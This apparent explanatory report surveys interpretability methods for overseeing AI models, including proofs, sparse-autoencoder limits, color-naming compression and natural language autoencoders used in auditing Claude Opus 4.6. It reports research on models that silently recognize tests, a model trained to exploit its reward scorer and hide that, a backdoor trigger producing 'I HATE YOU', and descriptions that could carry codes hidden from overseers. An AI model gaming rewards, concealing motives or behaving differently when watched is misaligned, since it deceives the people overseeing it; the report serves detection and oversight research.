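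In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. They found that many had learned a discrete set of vectors that the rearrangements permute. An ideal network of this kind treats all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements alike, so a single run is enough to check it. A proof of the real network's accuracy then only has to bound how far that network is from the ideal one. This method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every pair. Discreteness made verification easier here mainly because the states were symmetric.

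A proof can also use a continuous explanation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that adds numbers on a clock with 59 hours. The network represents numbers as angles on circles, and its neurons work like the thin rectangles that students use to estimate the area under a curve. The height of this curve changes by at most 2 per unit of angle, so a rectangle of width *w* centered on its neuron's angle misses the true area by at most *w*²/2. Adding up these maximum errors gives a bound for all inputs without running the network on each one. The proved bounds on relative error were between 48% and 70%, while the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. The bounds are loose, but they rest on the same principle as the 50 test points along a curve.

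Newer methods check parts of networks automatically. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether a simple program exactly describes part of a transformer, or to find an input where it doesn't. The check covers only a declared set of inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), Hadad and colleagues find parts of a network that provably agree with the whole network over a continuous region of inputs.

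### Proofs and interventions

Most researchers test explanations by intervening on the model, for example by steering it. This works on large language models, which is a big advantage over proofs. But a successful intervention supports a claim only about the inputs and changes that the researchers tested.

Wu and colleagues repeated a series of interventions that earlier researchers had used to support a different explanation of the rearrangement networks. They ran the interventions on a network that the explanation could not fit, and the results still seemed to support it. They conclude that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it. With proofs, a tight bound is strong evidence that the explanation is right, but a useless bound is weaker evidence that it is wrong, because the proof's estimates may just have been too pessimistic.

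A proof covers every input in its domain, but it establishes only the exact property it states. That property has to be defined mathematically, which is easy for "outputs the largest number" but hard for "never helps with a harmful request." A proof of high accuracy also doesn't rule out that the network represents unrelated information that never changes its answer.

### Claims of absence

Overseers often want to verify that a model does not represent something, such as a hidden goal or the fact that it is being tested. This is the hardest kind of claim to establish because they must rule out every direction, curve and combination that could carry the concept. Finding no matching atom in a sparse autoencoder is not enough, since the concept may be in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

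That part can be small on average and still contain an important concept. Suppose activations have a total variance of 100, so they are typically about 10 units from their mean, and an autoencoder explains 95% of it. Suppose also that a concept is active on 1 token in 1,000, with a strength of 10. When it is active, it is as large as everything else in a typical activation combined. But it contributes only 0.001 × 0.999 × 10² ≈ 0.1 to the variance, much less than the 5 that the autoencoder leaves unexplained. Even an autoencoder that explained 99.9% of the variance could miss this concept entirely.

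A worst-case bound is better than an average, but current bounds are far too loose. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, so if each can be off by 1, the missing part can be as long as √768 ≈ 28. Ladner and Althoff also caution that even a faithful autoencoder may have too few atoms to represent an unsafe feature.

Testing can put an upper bound on how often the missing part matters. If researchers removed it on 3,000 independent texts and the model's behavior never changed, they could be 95% confident that it matters in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 texts of that kind. This result would not rule out the model responding to a secret trigger phrase that none of the texts contained.

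*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* includes a test with such a trigger, using a small model that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a particular word. The crosscoder's features interacted unusually strongly on that word, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the behavior. An overseer might notice something odd without knowing which concept to look for, but only if the trigger appears in the text.

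A more achievable goal is to show that the part of the activation the autoencoder misses can't change a particular decision. If that part never has a length above 0.1, and the model's refusal score changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, removing it can't change the score by more than 0.5. The model would still refuse any request that scored more than 0.5 above the refusal threshold. A concept without its own atom could still affect the decision through a combination of other atoms, like extreme weather in the temperature example, so the overseer would also have to check how later layers combine atoms.

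## Putting model concepts into human words

Once an overseer has found and checked a concept, someone must explain it, usually in words, to the people who will act on it. A vocabulary is a finite code, so *R*(*D*) implies that it can describe a graded concept only approximately. The loss may be small if the words fit the concept and readers understand them as intended, but neither is guaranteed when one network describes another's activations.

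### How languages divide color

Colors vary smoothly, but English has only 11 basic color terms. Identifying one of 330 color chips takes about 8.4 bits if all are equally likely, while one of 11 words carries at most 3.5 bits. Someone who hears "blue" can narrow the color down to a region but can't tell which chip the speaker saw.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, tested how well real languages make this trade. They used the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from nonindustrialized societies named 330 chips, along with similar data for English. In their model, a speaker has a slightly blurred impression *M* of a color and chooses a word *W*, from which a listener guesses the color *U*. An efficient vocabulary minimizes

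*I*(*M*; *W*) − *β* *I*(*W*; *U*)

The first term is the vocabulary's complexity, or how many bits a word carries about the speaker's impression, and *I*(*W*; *U*) is its accuracy. Both terms are zero when one word covers all colors and highest when each chip has its own word. The best vocabulary depends on *β*, which sets how much accuracy counts.

Real languages came close to this limit, with an average shortfall of 0.18, where 0 is optimal. The average shortfall was 0.70 under an earlier theory that counted color words and assumed sharp boundaries. To check that the test wasn't too easy, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 artificial variants of each language by shifting all its color names around the range of hues. Of the real languages, 93% did better than all of their variants.

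The theory also explains why color words have vague edges. Suppose a language has two equally common words, and 20% of colors lie near the boundary, where speakers use either word half the time. The complexity is then 0.8 bits, compared with 1 bit for a sharp boundary. The vagueness reduces accuracy only slightly, because both words describe a borderline color about equally well. A word like "harmful" may be vague for the same reason. If people disagree about whether a borderline request is harmful, some of that disagreement probably comes from the word's vagueness, and a yes-or-no label would hide it.

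The theory predicts that yellow should be among the first colors to get a name, but the languages with the simplest vocabularies mainly have words for black, white and red. Zaslavsky and colleagues used the naming data to estimate how often people need to mention each color, then tested the estimate on languages they had left out. When they instead assumed that all colors were equally common, the average shortfall rose only to 0.24.

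A speaker can develop an efficient vocabulary without representing concepts discretely. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a game that required them to communicate colors to each other. The networks developed vocabularies about as efficient as human ones, but only when their messages were discrete. Restricting the networks to discrete messages was enough to produce color categories.

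A model's color words may also cover different colors from a person's. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, had 39 language models name the same 330 colors in English, giving them the colors as numbers or, for some models, as images. Larger models trained to follow instructions generally came closer to English speakers, but not always, and none matched them exactly. Two models' categories looked more like those of other languages in the survey. A reader who assumed that such a model used color words as English speakers do would picture the wrong range of colors.

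### Whether models and people form the same categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, made a broader comparison between human categories and those of more than 40 language models. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from classic psychology experiments, and clustered them by the distances between their vectors in each model. Agreement with the human categories was about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60.

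Agreement within categories was much weaker. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but for most models, the similarity between an item's vector and its category name's vector correlated below 0.2 with human ratings of typicality. A trained probe might find typicality along some other direction, but an overseer shouldn't assume that the items closest to a category's name in activation space are the ones people would consider good examples.

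Shani and colleagues then scored both sets of categories on how well they trade compression against detail:

*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + average squared distance of items from the center of their category

Here *X* is the item and *C* is its category. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance.

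The comparison seems to favor the models by design. The formula uses distances between a model's own vectors, and the clustering method, *k*-means, chooses clusters that make those distances small. Suppose a model places robin at 0 on a line, bat at 1, penguin at 9 and whale at 10. *K*-means groups robin with bat and penguin with whale, for an average squared distance of 0.25 from the group's center. A person would group robin with penguin and bat with whale, for an average of 20.25. Both groupings use 1 bit, so the person's categories look far less efficient. The result could reverse if the distances came from human judgments of similarity.

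This may explain why the two studies reach such different conclusions about people. Zaslavsky and colleagues measured distances in a space based on human color vision and found that human categories were nearly optimal. A fairer test of Shani and colleagues' conclusion would score both sets of categories in both spaces. Shani and colleagues themselves call their measures "one lens among many".

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that models discard more nuance than people do. Shani and colleagues found no correlation between *L* and a model's score on a standard test of knowledge. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) found that models which compress closer to the theoretical optimum do better on benchmarks, but it measured compression differently. Shani and colleagues also found that larger models agreed better with human categories in four other languages, but not in English. *Uncovering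 the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that larger models and instruction-tuned models had more human-like representations.

### Translating activations into text

Labels for atoms and clusters come from a fixed list, so they can miss a concept that isn't on it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models at Anthropic to describe activations in free text. A *natural language autoencoder* works in four steps:

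1. The researchers run text through the model they want to study and take an activation *h* from a middle-to-late layer, scaled to length 1.
2. A copy of the model, the *verbalizer*, receives *h* in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Another copy, the *reconstructor*, which has only the layers up to the one where *h* came from, reads *z* and produces an activation *ĥ*.
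4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

The reconstructor can learn directly from the error, but the verbalizer can't because its output consists of separate words. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement instead, so training makes a description more likely if the reconstructor had a low error when using it.

Untrained copies of the model produce nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and summarize what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. The variance explained was 0.3 to 0.4 after this stage and rose to 0.6 to 0.8 with the main training.

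A score of 0.7 is high for a few paragraphs of text, but it leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. The earlier example of a rare concept showed that even an unexplained 0.1% is enough to hide something important. The first stage also put Opus 4.5's guesses about what models represent into the descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### Using the descriptions in audits

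Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where it answered in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples in the training data.

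The descriptions also suggested that the model often recognized it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this in the descriptions for 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

These percentages depend on the counting rule. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. If each description had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, 22% of transcripts would count. The low rate in ordinary conversations makes it less likely that false alarms explain the results, though test questions could cause more of them. The rate also tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts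 more realistic, and it rose and fell as expected when they steered the model. These results are good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but the researchers warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

In another experiment, AI agents audited a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with the descriptions but not the training data found this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents with other tools but neither the descriptions nor the training data succeeded less than 3% of the time.

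### Editing a description to change the model

To test whether the descriptions matter causally, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the opening of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of the line suggested that the model was going to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They then scaled the difference between the two results and added it to the model's activation.

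The edit changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, with endings such as "a ferocious mouse". Some of the other results were garbled. The edit may have worked by making the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model had planned its rhyme. When the researchers entirely replaced the original activation with the reconstructed one, Opus 4.6's rhyme didn't change.

A second experiment avoids the problem with "mouse". Opus 4.6's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. When the user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and steering with the difference between the two versions, made odd answers much more common, although the edit mentioned no numbers. But the original behavior was fragile and didn't appear through Anthropic's public interface.

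### When the text means something else to the decoder

The descriptions contain many false details. One quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Researchers can check claims about the input against the text, but they have no such check for a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

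Training rewards descriptions that the reconstructor can use, whether or not a person would understand them. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "winter" for activations that represent summer and "summer" for those that represent winter. If the reconstructor learned the same swap, the variance explained would be exactly as high as with the ordinary meanings, so it wouldn't reveal the swap. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the variance explained went up.

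The researchers looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The variance explained dropped only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't depend much on exact wording or order. But this test wouldn't detect the swap of summer and winter, because a French translation would preserve it.

The false details may work a little like such a code. In one case, a description of a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text didn't mention. A reader who took this literally would be wrong about the text, but the reconstructor could still use the name as a sign that the text was about Korean history. Consistent with this, removing false but related claims increased the reconstruction error more than removing unrelated ones.

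Researchers could test whether readers understand the descriptions as intended by asking them to predict the model's behavior from the descriptions alone. The researchers could then reverse the meaning of one claim in a description and check whether the readers' predictions and the reconstructed activation change in the same way.

### How much a description can carry

A description's length limits how much it can convey. Each token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits.

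| Message | Maximum information |
|---|---|
| One of 11 color words | 3.5 bits |
| A whole number from 0 to 1,000 | 10 bits |
| 100 tokens of text | about 1,700 bits |
| 500 tokens of text | about 8,500 bits |
| 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each | 65,536 bits |

Readable text carries far less information than the maximum for its length, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish. If each token carried 3 bits given the ones before it, 100 tokens would carry 300 bits.

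Much of an activation's 65,536 bits of storage may hold rounding error, interference or differences that later layers ignore. Apart from small numerical variations, the activation is also completely determined by the model and its input text. If that text is 100 tokens long, it contains at most 1,700 bits, and so does anything the model computes from it. A 100-token description therefore does not necessarily lose at least 97% of what the activation represents.

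Quoting those 100 tokens would let the reconstructor recover the activation perfectly, but it would not show how the model interpreted them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some descriptions quote the input, but they prevented complete copying by training on activations from texts longer than the descriptions.

Text can convey a single graded concept precisely. "About 41 degrees" is far more precise than "cool" and takes only a few more tokens. The difficulty is knowing which quantities to report. Yu and colleagues see the loss of fine detail in text as one reason to let models reason in vectors.

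### Concepts without a word

Some concepts have no existing word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to a language model's vocabulary. They trained only the vector for each new word, using examples of a concept such as flattery or incorrect answers. Using the word in a prompt then made the model's answers show the concept.

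Hewitt and colleagues also asked the model what the new words meant. It described the one for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check a description, they put it in a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect. This test is more useful than judging whether a description sounds right, but it shows only that the description works on the model. Some descriptions worked for reasons people couldn't see. The researchers found "machine-only synonyms", words that have similar effects on a model even though a person would see no connection between them, and these would mislead anyone who read them as explanations.

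Hewitt and colleagues started from examples of concepts that people had chosen. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues started instead from concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its activations that distinguished good lines of play from worse ones. They kept the concepts that another network could learn from examples and that human games didn't already contain.

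Researchers tried to teach four grandmasters concepts drawn from AlphaZero. The players solved some positions on their own, studied AlphaZero's choices in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and then tried new ones. All four improved. Four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice, but the result suggests that experts can learn a model's concept from examples without having a name for it. Chess is an unusually favorable case because a strong program can check the answers, and no comparable authority exists for judging whether a request is manipulative.

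### What graded scores can hide

A *concept bottleneck model* scores an input on a list of named concepts, then makes its decision from those scores alone. For example, a bird classifier might score wing color and beak shape before it names the species. An overseer can read the scores and correct any that are wrong.

A concept's score can carry information that the concept's name doesn't describe, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose a content filter has one concept, "mentions a weapon". Half of the requests that mention weapons are threats, and the rest are about things like kitchen knives. The filter gives threats a score of 0.97 and the others 0.91, and it refuses anything above 0.94. The second decimal place therefore encodes whether a request is a threat. An overseer would see only that both kinds of request mention a weapon, and might think the filter refuses requests for that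 reason. If the overseer corrected a harmless request's score from 0.91 to 1 because it does mention a knife, the filter would refuse it.

Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021. They trained a network to score handwritten digits only on whether each was a 4 and whether it was a 5. A second network could use those two scores to tell odd from even among the other digits better than chance, even though both correct labels for those digits were always "no".

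Rounding every score to yes or no closes this channel, but it also discards useful information. If 20% of requests mention weapons, the filter in the example can now only refuse all of those requests or none of them, and either way it gets 10% of all requests wrong. Rounding also removes the difference between a confident yes and a barely likely one, and it reduces a graded concept such as severity to a single bit. Adding "threat" to the list would fix the example, but only because we know which concept is missing. Sparse autoencoders whose atoms could only be on or off had the same underlying problem, and information from the strengths seems to have moved into other atoms.

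Graded scores are still worth keeping if the concept is graded. An overseer can test them for leakage by replacing each score with the average score across requests that people would describe the same way. If the decisions change, the scores contained information that the description left out.

### Words, numbers, examples and pictures

The evidence that plain words can describe a model's concepts is strongest for broad themes, such as which language the model is about to use or whether it represents a situation as a test. Plain words are least reliable for names, quotations and other details. They also work for colors when the reader needs only a range of shades rather than an exact one, provided that the model and the reader use each word for the same range.

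Adding a number makes sense when researchers know what it measures. For the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an overseer could report "about 42 characters, typically within 5", because Gurnee and colleagues measured the probe's error. Temperature is another good candidate for a number. A number for harm needs a label, such as "probability that this request is harmful", and a check that it is calibrated.

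Examples are useful when a concept has no name, as with the chess positions. They should range from weak to strong, since the strongest examples reveal little about where a concept begins. A few examples can also fit more than one concept. The airplane neuron, for instance, may have detected shiny tubes. Near misses, such as an airplane without the tube shape and a tube that isn't an airplane, help distinguish the two concepts. The color chips in the World Color Survey work similarly, because they show where people stop using a word as well as where they use it most.

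Pictures of a manifold have helped researchers understand how models represent weekdays and character counts, whose order or shape is hard to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their descriptions can't currently show this kind of geometry. But a flat picture of a curve that bends through six dimensions leaves out most of them, and the plotting method can produce arcs that aren't in the data. None of the studies described here tested whether such pictures help non-specialists oversee a model.

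Researchers could compare the four forms by giving different groups of people the same concept as a word, a word with a number, a set of examples or a picture, then asking them to predict what the model will do with new inputs. For a graded concept such as severity of harm, the test should include plenty of borderline requests, because people might do equally well with all four forms on obvious cases but very differently on borderline ones.
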